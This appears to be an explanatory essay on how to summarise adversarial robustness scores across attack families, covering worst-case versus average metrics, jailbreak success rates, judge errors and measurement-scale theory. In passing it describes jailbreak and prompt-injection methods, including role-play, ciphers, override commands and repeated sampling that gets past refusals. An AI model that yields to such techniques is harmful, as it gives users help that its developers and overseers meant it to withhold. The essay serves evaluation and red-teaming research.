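# Averaging, worst case or no single number: how to summarise robustness across families of attacks

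## Attack families and the table of scores to be summarised

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep behaving correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers measure it by attacking the model and counting how often it still behaves correctly. A model that withstands one kind of attack may fail badly under another, so a careful evaluation produces several scores for each model. People who have to act on the evaluation usually want a single figure. An evaluator can report the mean of the scores, the lowest score, or the full list, and this choice can change how the models rank.

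Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label. The attacker starts with a picture that the model labels correctly and alters it until the label changes, although a person would still see the same thing in it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the result an adversarial example, "a modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior". The alteration may be a slight rotation or a change to the pixels too faint to notice. Researchers have also fooled classifiers with physical changes, by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

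Developers train language models to refuse certain requests. In a jailbreak, the user words a forbidden request so that the model complies, for instance by asking it to play a character without rules or by writing the request in a cipher. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The model receives this text together with its legitimate instructions and follows the planted ones.

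### Terms

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a method or a kind of permitted change. Small pixel changes are one family, spatial distortions such as rotations and shifts are another, and role-play prompts are a third. Evaluators choose where to draw the boundaries. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests image classifiers against twelve adversarial attacks, four for each of three ways of measuring the size of a pixel change, and an evaluator could count these as three families or twelve. Attacks with different names may also be nearly identical. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, points to two popular image attacks that differ only in an initial random step, so running both adds little.

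A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what resources the attacker may use. For an image classifier, it might state that the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model, and may change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. The attacker's knowledge can range from full access to the model's internals, which NIST calls white-box, to only being able to send inputs and read the answers. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness either cannot be disproved or is disproved at once, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for a different one. Some authors use the term only for the list of changes a model may face in testing.

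Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model behaves correctly under a given attack. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended image classifiers from a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the most robust classifier had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. It therefore got about 25 in 100 pictures wrong under attack, including about 6 that it would have got wrong anyway.

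A robust accuracy such as 75.28% already combines many results. For each picture, the evaluator checks whether any permitted change defeats the model, which is a worst case, and then averages the answers over all the pictures. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% carries no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. Combining scores across families adds another step, for which evaluators have no settled convention.

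Evaluators of language models usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved. They collect harmful requests, apply an attack to each, and have a judge (a person, a word-matching rule or another model) decide whether the reply does what the attacker wanted. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that the name is misleading, because the rate counts goals (here, the harmful requests) rather than attempts, and an evaluator may make many attempts at each goal. If every test input carries one goal and the model handles every input correctly when nobody attacks, the attack success rate is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

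An attack family's success rate can change between versions of one product. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), one-shot persuasion, the family that needed the fewest resources, succeeded 0.42% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5 model and 7.63% against the next point release. On that later release, a full search over many prompts had a success rate within one percentage point of one-shot persuasion's.

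A static attack set is a list of attacks fixed before the defence was built or without regard to it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses or designs attacks to beat it. The difference matters because a defence can stop an attack without removing the weakness behind it. Many attacks on images follow the model's gradient, which shows how the model's error responds to a change in each pixel. Some defences flatten or scramble the gradient so that standard attacks fail, but images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them by querying the model and observing its labels. Text defences can have the same problem. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had low attack success rates on a static benchmark.

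### Three models and three families

In this invented example, an evaluator tests models A, B and C on the same 100 inputs against attack families F1, F2 and F3, and records whether the model still behaves correctly on each input. The inputs could be photographs to label or harmful requests to refuse. All figures are numbers of inputs out of 100, except the averages, which are means of these numbers.

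| Model | F1 | F2 | F3 | Average score | Worst-family score | Per-input worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 20 | 12 |
| B | 65 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 | 15 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 75 | 51.7 | 40 | 40 |

The average score is the mean over the families, with equal weights. Model A ranks first with (90 + 20 + 70) / 3 = 60, followed by B and then C. The worst-family score is a model's lowest robust accuracy over the families tested. B ranks first with 45, followed by C with 40, and A is last with 20 because F2 defeats it on 80 inputs. The per-input worst case is the share of inputs that survive every attack tested. C ranks first with 40, followed by B with 15 and A with 12, the reverse of the order by average score.

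One can also leave the scores uncombined. A model's profile is the list of its scores, one for each family. Profiles are enough to rank two models when one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every family and better on at least one. In the example no model dominates another. A beats B on F1 and F3 but loses on F2; A beats C on F1 only; B beats C on F1 and F2 but loses on F3. A dominant model has the higher average and a worst-family score at least as high, but it can have the lower per-input worst case, because that figure depends on which inputs each family breaks and the profile records only how many.

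### How model B loses 85 inputs

Model B keeps at least 45 inputs under each family and yet only 15 under all of them, because the families break different inputs. F1 breaks 35 of B's inputs, F2 breaks 45 and F3 breaks 55. That makes 135 breaks, and they could fall like this:

| Families that break the input | Number of B's inputs |
|---|---|
| F1 only | 10 |
| F2 only | 10 |
| F3 only | 15 |
| F1 and F2 | 10 |
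| F1 and F3 | 15 |
| F2 and F3 | 25 |
| None | 15 |

An attacker who must use one family for all 100 inputs does best against B with F3, which leaves 45 inputs unbroken. An attacker who can choose the most effective family for each input leaves only 15 unbroken. Choosing per input doesn't help against C, because F1 and F2 break the same 60 inputs, F3 breaks 25 of those 60, and the other 40 resist every family.

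In symbols, let s be 1 if the model still behaves correctly on a given input under a given family, and 0 if it does not. Then

- worst-family score = minimum over families of (mean over inputs of s)
- per-input worst case = mean over inputs of (minimum over families of s)

The two formulas apply the same operations in a different order. The per-input worst case can never exceed the worst-family score, because an input that survives every family also survives the worst one, but it can be much lower. B's three family scores are compatible with any per-input worst case from 0, if every input is broken by at least one family, to 45, if F3 breaks every input that F1 or F2 breaks. Readers therefore need the results for individual inputs to calculate the per-input figure, and many published tables leave these out.

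A gap of 30 points, like B's, is probably unusual. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, measured both quantities on classifiers of handwritten digits. Their three families of attack limited the largest change to any one pixel, the sum of all the changes, or the overall (Euclidean) length of the changes. One model, trained on the most damaging of the three for each picture, classified 71.7%, 62.6% and 56.0% of the pictures correctly under attack. Its average was 63.4% and its per-input worst case was 52.4%, less than four points below its worst family. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that most pictures resist either every family or none, because the average and the per-input figure were close on their best models. That pattern is nearer to model C than to model B. Carlini and colleagues also say that the result for the single worst attack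 is often very close to the per-input result, though they still recommend reporting the per-input result. It is less clear how far this carries over to families as different as ciphers and role-play.

### The same disagreement in published tables

The average score and the score on the worst family differ in real evaluations. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) ranks image classifiers by both. Across ten classifiers in *Auto-ART* (2026), the average over several kinds of pixel change was 11.2 points above the worst case.

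For language models, Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran five families of jailbreak against seven openly downloadable models, with 50 prompts per family. The families were direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, commands that pretend to cancel the safety rules, and obfuscation, which covers ciphers and odd spellings. These are attack success rates, so low numbers are good. Here are three of the seven models:

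| Model | Direct | Role-play | Hypothetical | Override | Obfuscation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 64 | 17.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0 | 6 | 32 | 0 | 62 | 20.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0 | 14 | 56 | 4 | 56 | 26.0 |

Llama-3-8B has the lowest average of the seven models, but Gemma2-9B has the lowest worst-family rate, at 56% against 64% for Llama-3-8B. A buyer would therefore choose Llama-3-8B by average and Gemma2-9B by worst family. Phi-4-14B averages 20% but reaches 62% on obfuscation. Another model in the study, Llama-3.1-8B, dominates Phi-4-14B, tying with it on three families and doing slightly better on the other two.

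The table shows that the two summaries can disagree on real data, but it is weak evidence about which of the models is safer. The difference between 64% and 56% is four prompts out of fifty, with one reply sampled for each. The judge was Phi-4-14B, itself one of the models being tested, and nobody had validated its labels against human ones. The scoring was also lenient towards the attacker, because a reply counted as a success even when it gave only partial or heavily hedged help. The judge rated 7.1% of the replies to obfuscated prompts as fully harmful.

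The scores in the invented example are exact by construction, so they have no such noise, but the summaries still disagree. If a regulator required a score of at least 40, all three models would pass on the average, B and C would pass on the worst family, and only C would pass on the per-input worst case. A buyer would choose A, B or C depending on which column they used. A developer who replaced A with B in the next release could truthfully report that average robustness fell by 5 points and that worst-family robustness rose by 25. The regulator, the buyer and the developer each want to know something about how the model will perform in use, and the question is which of these numbers, if any, measures that.

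## What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose an evaluator tries an attack on 100 harmful requests and 40 succeed. The 40% success rate describes only those requests, but a buyer or regulator wants to know something broader, such as how often the model would give in to requests of that kind once people are using it. That broader quantity is the estimand, and the measured 40% is an estimate of it. Averaging the rates of several attack families, or taking the worst, makes sense only if the rates estimate comparable quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rates in published jailbreak research often don't.

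### What fixes the estimand

In their account, four choices determine what an attack success rate estimates. The success criterion determines which replies count as harmful. The distribution of goals determines which requests the rate covers, for instance all the harmful requests that a product's users send. The conditions specify the attacker's knowledge and budget, and how the operator has configured the model. Finally, because an attacker may make many attempts at one request, the evaluator needs a rule for turning the results into a single success or failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate is not a property of the model alone, since a new procedure or scoring rule changes the number while the model stays the same.

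Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands can be meaningfully compared. Measurement validity requires that each measured rate accurately reflects its estimand. They illustrate a failure of coherence with a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Recruiting more patients would not make that comparison meaningful.

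Badly chosen requests can undermine validity. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, and other researchers have reused them. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found one request where complying would clearly break the policy, two where it would not, and seven that were borderline. Another request in the set asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it raises a model's attack success rate, even though there is nothing wrong with answering it.

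In the invented example, models A, B and C are all tested on the same 100 inputs under every attack family, so differences between their scores can't come from the choice of inputs. A table assembled from separate papers doesn't rule this out, because one family may have been tested on much easier requests than another.

### Any success in 392 tries

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example concerns the rule for combining attempts. Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, with the existing method GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat, a Meta model from 2023. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But they collected only one reply per request for GCG and 392 for Generation Exploitation. A scoring model picked the most promising of the 392, and they counted a success if the judge called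 that reply harmful, which is close to counting any success in 392 tries.

The effect of the extra tries is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability that one try succeeds on a given request, and suppose that the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

- probability of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

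If p = 0.01 and k = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. A request on which an attack succeeds once in a hundred tries would therefore almost certainly count as a success for Generation Exploitation and almost certainly as a failure for GCG, so the figures 0.89 and 0.31 don't show which method is more effective. GCG produces hundreds of candidate prompts for each request, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count GCG as successful if any of 392 candidates succeeded.

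The one-try rate applies to an attacker who asks once and gives up, and the 392-try rate applies to one who uses a script to keep trying. An evaluator should choose which rate to report based on the threat model.

The name of a counting rule can mislead, because "Top-1" refers to two different rules. Chu and colleagues use it for the share of requests on which at least one variant of an attack works. Yu and colleagues, who developed the jailbreak method GPTFuzzer, use it for the success rate of the single best variant over all requests. If families replace variants, the first is the per-input worst case and the second is the worst-family score, both expressed as attack success rates.

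### Requests differ in how easily they break

Each request has its own one-try success probability p, so the expected success rate for a set of requests after k tries is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k. The mean of p alone doesn't determine this rate. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. If all 100 requests have p = 0.2, the expected rate is also 20% after one try, but almost 100% after 49.

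Chouldechova and colleagues observed this effect when they reran part of Huang and colleagues' experiment. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings, then added two settings with a higher temperature, which makes a model's replies more random. The one-try success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one, which is enough when there are 49 tries.

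Which of two attack families is stronger can depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini with 159 harmful requests. One method was behind at one try but ahead at 15, and at 1,000 tries its success rate was 92.6%, against 75.2% for the other.

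Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries from only 100. The obvious method takes each request's observed success rate as its p and applies the formula. Its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, because a request with no success in 100 tries gets p = 0 and is predicted never to succeed. When they instead fitted a smooth distribution of p across requests, the average error fell to 1.7 points.

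### Asking again as a baseline

If extra tries raise every method's score, a sophisticated attack should beat plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues. They sent each request in its original wording 50 times at temperature 2.0 and counted a success if the judge rated at least one reply successful. The success rate was 0.83, compared with the 0.31 that Chu and colleagues had reported for the same requests with one reply each. Chu and colleagues had also tested 17 jailbreak methods on this model, with about 50 tries per request. The best scored 0.88, and most of the others scored below 0.6.

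Before claiming that one attack family is stronger than another, an evaluator needs to at least give both the same number of tries and compare the results with repeating the plain request that many times. Without the plain repeats, a family's score may mostly reflect how often the evaluator asked.

The 0.83 is itself uncertain. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from Chu and colleagues, so they do not compare it directly with the 0.88, and some of the 160 requests are harmless. High temperatures also produce muddled text, which a judge may misread. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 50 requests, 100 replies to each and a more usual temperature of 0.8. The success rate was 80% using Huang and colleagues' classifier, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, 50% using a Qwen3 language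 model with a written scoring guide, and about 42% in an informal check by hand. Simply repeating a request does seem to get past many refusals, but probably fewer than the 0.83 suggests.

### How judge errors change the rate

A judge makes two kinds of error, missing real successes and reporting false ones. Let a be the true success rate. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For a single try per request,

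- expected measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe systems, each with a = 0.5. The judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly, but its mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. As a result, one system appears to have a success rate of 0.46 and the other 0.60. The error rates below follow from those figures.

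| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

With more requests, the measured rates would settle closer to 0.46 and 0.60, so a significance test would eventually indicate a difference between two systems that have none. This can happen even when the judge is known to have the same accuracy on both systems.

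An evaluator who knows the error rates can undo the damage by solving the equation for a:

- a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with error rates estimated from a sample whose true labels are known. The correction gives 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 for both systems, but the evaluator needs separate error rates for each. Applying X's rates to Y gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73, and the false gap grows from 14 points to 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction magnifies such mismatches, and more so as TPR − FPR gets smaller. In Fiedler's test on ordinary biology exam questions, with no attacker involved, a shared correction ranked two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

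### Error rates that differ by family

Attack families are likely to have different judge error rates because they lead models to write different kinds of reply. A role-play prompt may produce a story and a cipher may produce garbled text, while most judges learned from plainer examples. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attack methods against three small models with three judges. The keyword judge counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Here are the success rates for two of the methods, with the average over all eight:

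| | Keyword judge | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first of the eight families under the keyword judge and the classifier, and last under Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's final replies and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. Qwen3 scores persuasion far higher than the classifier does, so it is not consistently the strictest judge. Nobody checked Qwen3's verdicts against independent labels in this study, so the table can't show which judge's scores are closest to the truth. It does show that the choice of judge can reorder the families and move their average by more than 40 points.

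Human labels give more direct evidence. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected them for 6,642 replies and tested four judges on a subset where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On replies to unaltered requests, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful, the attack with the highest rate in one comparison fell to the lowest.

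These results probably make judges look worse than they are in everyday use. The human labellers saw only replies that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. For the same reason, the correction removes false successes but can't restore successful attacks that the other judge missed.

False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that it will report a success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 tries, even if the model never produces a harmful reply. After 392 tries the figure would be 98%, the same as the formula gave for a model that really does produce a harmful reply in 1% of tries. Real false positives probably cluster on certain requests, which would lower both numbers. Still, a family that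 uses many tries gives the judge more chances to err than a family that uses one, so the same judge can inflate the first family's score much more.

Suppose the inputs in the invented example are harmful requests, and the judge is perfect on F1 and F3 but misses half of the successful attacks under F2. The judge detects only 40 of model A's 80 failures under F2, so A's measured F2 score, which is also its worst-family score, rises from 20 to 60. B and C keep their worst-family scores of 45 and 40, which come from F1 or F3, so A moves from last place to first. A's average rises from 60 to 73.3, a third as much as its F2 score, because F2 is one of three families in the mean.

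## Which calculations the scale of the scores allows

Suppose the judge makes no errors and every family gets the same number of tries. Model A's scores, 90 of 100 inputs kept under F1 and 20 under F2, are then accurate, but adding them may still be a mistake. If we add people's heights to their weights, for example, which of two people has the larger total may depend on whether the heights are in metres or centimetres. Measurement theory studies which calculations give conclusions that don't depend on such choices of scale, and we can use it to test both the average score and the worst-family score.

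### Scale types and meaningful statements

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their values can be changed without losing information. A length in centimetres carries the same information as that length in inches, so multiplying every length by 2.54 is permitted. Adding 10 to every length is not, because an object twice as long as another would no longer have twice the value.

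| Scale type | Permitted changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant and add a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Mass, length |
| Absolute | None | Counting |

The absolute type comes from *Measurement of Pollution*, a set of lectures by the mathematician Fred Roberts. Stevens himself classed counting as a ratio scale. He also included a nominal type, whose numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts.

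On an ordinal scale, the size of the gap between two values carries no information. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) gives the example of an air quality scale from 1 (unhealthy) to 5 (excellent), which could equally well use the numbers 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23.

A statement is meaningful, in the technical sense, if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. "Today's high temperature was 5% above yesterday's" is meaningless because it can be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius. "I weigh 1,000 times as much as the Statue of Liberty" is meaningful because it is false whatever unit of weight is used.

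Comparisons of averages can fail this test. In an example from Roberts, experts rate the loudness of machines from 1 (quiet) to 5 (extremely loud). One group of machines gets 5, 3 and 1, an average of 3. Another gets 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.33, so the second group seems louder. If only the order of the levels matters, the evaluator could equally have numbered them 30, 40, 65, 75 and 100. The averages are then 65 and 63.33, and the first group seems louder. The second group has the higher median on both scales.

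### Which merging rules survive

Having several scores per object raises a further problem, because each score may have its own unit. The measurement theorists Louis Narens and Duncan Luce discussed raters who score the same objects in different units. In the version below, which uses invented numbers, rater 2 switches to a unit one tenth the size. The geometric mean of two scores is the square root of their product.

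| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object X | 6 | 2 | 4 | 3.46 |
| Object Y | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.16 |
| Object X, new unit | 6 | 20 | 13 | 10.95 |
| Object Y, new unit | 2 | 50 | 26 | 10 |

X has the higher arithmetic mean before the change of unit and Y has the higher one after it, although neither rater has changed their opinion. X's geometric mean stays about 10% higher than Y's, because the new unit multiplies both geometric means by the square root of 10.

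Mathematicians have worked out which merging functions, meaning rules that turn several scores into one, remain usable on each type of scale. They write the permitted changes as an equation and solve it for the unknown rule F. If the scores x₁, …, xₙ are on ratio scales with independent units and the merged score is to be on a ratio scale too, the equation is

- F(r₁x₁, …, rₙxₙ) = R(r₁, …, rₙ) × F(x₁, …, xₙ) for all positive r₁, …, rₙ

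where R is a positive factor that depends only on the changes of unit. If all scores are positive and F is continuous, F must be a constant times a product of powers of the scores. Aczél and Roberts (1989), in *On the possible merging functions*, added two conditions: F treats all the scores alike, and it returns x when every score is x. Only the geometric mean satisfies them all. With the same two conditions, the arithmetic mean is the only solution when the scores are on interval scales that share a unit but have independent zero points, and the merged score is on an interval scale.

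Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, survey the results for ordinal scales. If all the scores share one ordinal scale, a continuous rule that meets Aczél and Roberts's two conditions must be an order statistic, which returns the score at a fixed rank, such as the minimum or the median (of an odd number of scores). If each score has its own ordinal scale, a continuous rule can depend on at most one of the scores, so a rule that treats the scores alike must give every object the same result.

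An example with two families shows why. Suppose model X is ahead on the first family and model Y on the second. Stretching each family's scale separately can turn their scores into those of any other pair of models that disagrees in the same way, whatever the size of the two gaps. So when the families disagree, a rule whose ranking is unaffected by such stretching must either always rank the models by the same family or always rank them as tied.

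Robust accuracy can also be exactly 0% or 100%, and the order-preserving changes that Marichal and Mesiar allow keep these endpoints fixed. This allows some discontinuous rules, such as counting the attack families under which a model fails on every input. No model in the running example scores 0% or 100%, so that rule ranks A, B and C equal.

These theorems cover rules that score each model from its own results. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that compare models family by family without calculating an overall score for each model. Dominance is one such rule, and its result doesn't change when each family's scores are rescaled separately, because it uses only the order of the models within each family.

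### What scale robust accuracy is on

Model A's score of 90 under F1 is a count of inputs. Rescaling it would make it false, so as a frequency it is on an absolute scale. Across the three families, A handles 180 of 300 tests correctly, B handles 165 and C handles 155. The averages of 60, 55 and 51.7 are these totals as percentages, so the statement that A has the highest average is meaningful and true. A's average is the chance that it passes a test drawn at random from the 300, which makes it equivalent to an expected loss against an attacker who picks families at random. The worst-family scores are also frequencies, so comparing them is equally meaningful.

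Most readers want to know how well the model resists attack, and the 90 is only an indirect measure of that, because it depends on how strong an attack the evaluator chose. Suppose F1 allows pixel changes of up to 8/255, F2 allows rotations of up to 30 degrees, and F3 allows shifts of up to 3 pixels. If the F1 limit were 4/255 instead, all the F1 scores would probably be higher. No standard conversion exists between degrees of rotation and sizes of pixel change. The evaluator sets the strength of each family separately, much as the raters chose their own units.

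Giving each family of attacks the same number of tries against a language model removes one difference between the families, but it does not make the attacks equally strong. One try might be a cipher applied automatically, and another a role-play that took someone an hour to write.

The effect of an attack's strength on the scores depends on the attack. For example, if an attack makes k independent tries and every input has the same chance q of surviving each one, the expected score is q^k. Doubling k squares the expected score (as a fraction), and cutting k to a quarter takes its fourth root. Both changes keep the models in the same order within the family.

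In real attacks, some inputs are easier to break than others, so even the order of the models within one family may depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Treating each family's scores as a separate ordinal scale of resistance is therefore a fairly generous assumption.

Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Stevens's scale types to AI, classing a leaderboard ranking as ordinal and energy use as ratio. Perrier also warns that a single scale of capability may not exist when one system is better than another at some tasks and worse at others. The same problem arises for the robustness of models A, B and C, whose ranking depends on the attack.

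### Rescaling one family

In the running example, let F1 and F3 be families of prompts with 20 tries each, and use the simple case above. Cutting F1 to 5 tries takes the fourth root of its scores. Model A's 0.90 becomes 0.974, B's 0.65 becomes 0.898 and C's 0.40 becomes 0.795. In percentages,

| Model | F1, fourth root | F2 | F3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.4 | 20 | 70 | 62.5 |
| B | 89.8 | 55 | 45 | 63.3 |
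| C | 79.5 | 40 | 75 | 64.8 |

A is still best on F1 and C is still worst, but the order by average has reversed from A, B, C to C, B, A. A's lead over C on F1 has shrunk from 50 points to about 18, which is no longer enough to offset A's low score on F2.

The worst-family score may look safer, because taking a minimum involves no addition. Leave F1 as it was and raise F3 to 40 tries, which squares the F3 scores:

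| Model | F1 | F2 | F3, squared | Worst-family score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 49 | 20 |
| B | 65 | 55 | 20.25 | 20.25 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 56.25 | 40 |

C now has the best worst-family score instead of B, although the order of the models on F3 has not changed. Finding a minimum requires judging B's 45 on F3 to be worse than its 55 on F2, which compares levels across families. The median has the same weakness. It ranks A first in the original table, with 70, but after F3 is squared it ranks B first, with 55 against 49 for A.

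The average and the minimum need different kinds of comparability. For an average, gains must be comparable, so that one point on F1 is worth as much as one point on F2. For a minimum, levels must be comparable. Four changes to the running example show the difference:

| Change | Best average | Best worst-family score |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | B |
| Fourth root of F1 only | C | B |
| Square of F3 only | A | C |
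| Add 30 points to F2 only | A | A |
| Fourth root of all three families | B | B |

Adding 30 points to every model's score on one of the three families raises every average by 10, so the order by average stays the same, but it lifts A's worst score from 20 to 50. Taking the fourth root of every score keeps the order of the models' worst scores, because it never changes which of two scores is lower, but it changes the size of the differences between scores, which affect the average. Economists make the same distinction between comparing differences and comparing levels when they combine the welfare of different people, and it comes up again with Arrow's theorem.

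The per-input worst case cannot be computed from the family scores alone, so the merging theorems do not cover it. It still depends on the strength of each attack, because a stronger F3 would break more inputs.

### Computer benchmarks and the geometric mean

Computer engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tested machines on several programs and wanted a single score for each machine. They often divided each result by a reference machine's result and averaged the ratios. Roberts reproduces a 1986 example from Fleming and Wallace, with three systems and five benchmarks, and treats higher numbers as better.

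| System | Arithmetic mean relative to R | Arithmetic mean relative to M | Geometric mean relative to R | Geometric mean relative to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| M | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Z | 1.07 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Z has the best arithmetic mean when results are normalised to R, but R has the best when they are normalised to M. The geometric mean gives the order R, M, Z in both cases. Fleming and Wallace proved that the geometric mean is the only rule that treats the benchmarks alike, returns the common value when all results are equal, and gives the same answer whether two sets of results are multiplied before or after averaging.

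The same reversal can happen with robustness scores. An evaluator might divide each score in the running example by a reference model's score on the same attack family. With A as the reference, the averages are 1.00 for A, 1.37 for B and 1.17 for C, so B ranks first. With C as the reference, they are 1.23, 1.20 and 1.00, so A ranks first.

James Smith objected to the geometric mean in a 1988 reply because it does not track total running time. The raw figures behind the table illustrate his point if read as running times, where lower is better. Z then has the best geometric mean, but its five times add up to 66,708, against 40,787 for R and 34,362 for M. Someone who runs each program once and cares about the total wait should add up the times, which already share a unit.

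Rankings by geometric mean also depend on how robustness is scored. For robust accuracy, the geometric means are 54.4 for B, 50.1 for A and 49.3 for C, so B is best. For attack success rates, where lower is better, they are 28.8 for A, 44.2 for B and 44.8 for C, so A is best. The geometric mean is only guaranteed to preserve rankings when the unit changes, and subtracting a score from 100 is not a change of unit. The arithmetic mean ranks the models the same way on either measure. Taking the fourth root of F1 also changes the winner by geometric mean, from B to C.

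An evaluator could use the geometric mean on a different measurement, the smallest change that defeats the model, instead of fixing the attack strength and counting failures. This change might be measured in pixel steps for one family and degrees for another, each a ratio scale with its own unit. The ranking by geometric mean would be the same with angles in degrees or radians. However, it would treat doubling the rotation as equivalent to doubling the pixel change, and the evaluator would have to justify that. Alternatively, the evaluator could convert every family to a common unit, such as the money a successful attack costs.

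### Arithmetic on ordered categories

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10, raises the same difficulty. An analyst picks ordered categories, such as low or high attack complexity, and a formula turns them into numbers. Critics object that this does arithmetic on ordinal ratings, which show which flaw is easier to exploit but not by how much.

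In version 3.1, low complexity counts as 0.77 and high complexity as 0.44. A flaw that an attacker can reach over a network gets 0.85, and one that requires local access gets 0.55. The formula multiplies these numbers as part of a subscore for how easy the flaw is to exploit. Take two flaws that are otherwise alike:

- local access, low complexity: 0.55 × 0.77 = 0.42
- network access, high complexity: 0.85 × 0.44 = 0.37

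The local flaw counts as easier to exploit. If high complexity were worth 0.55 instead of 0.44, it would still rank below low complexity, but the network flaw would score 0.47 and move ahead. The order of the categories therefore doesn't determine which flaw to fix first, and the ranking is only as well justified as the choice of 0.44 over 0.55.

### Objections to Stevens

Many statisticians reject the idea that scale type should decide which calculations are allowed. Stevens himself admitted that psychologists often averaged ordinal scores and that this often led to fruitful results. He thought outlawing the practice would do no good.

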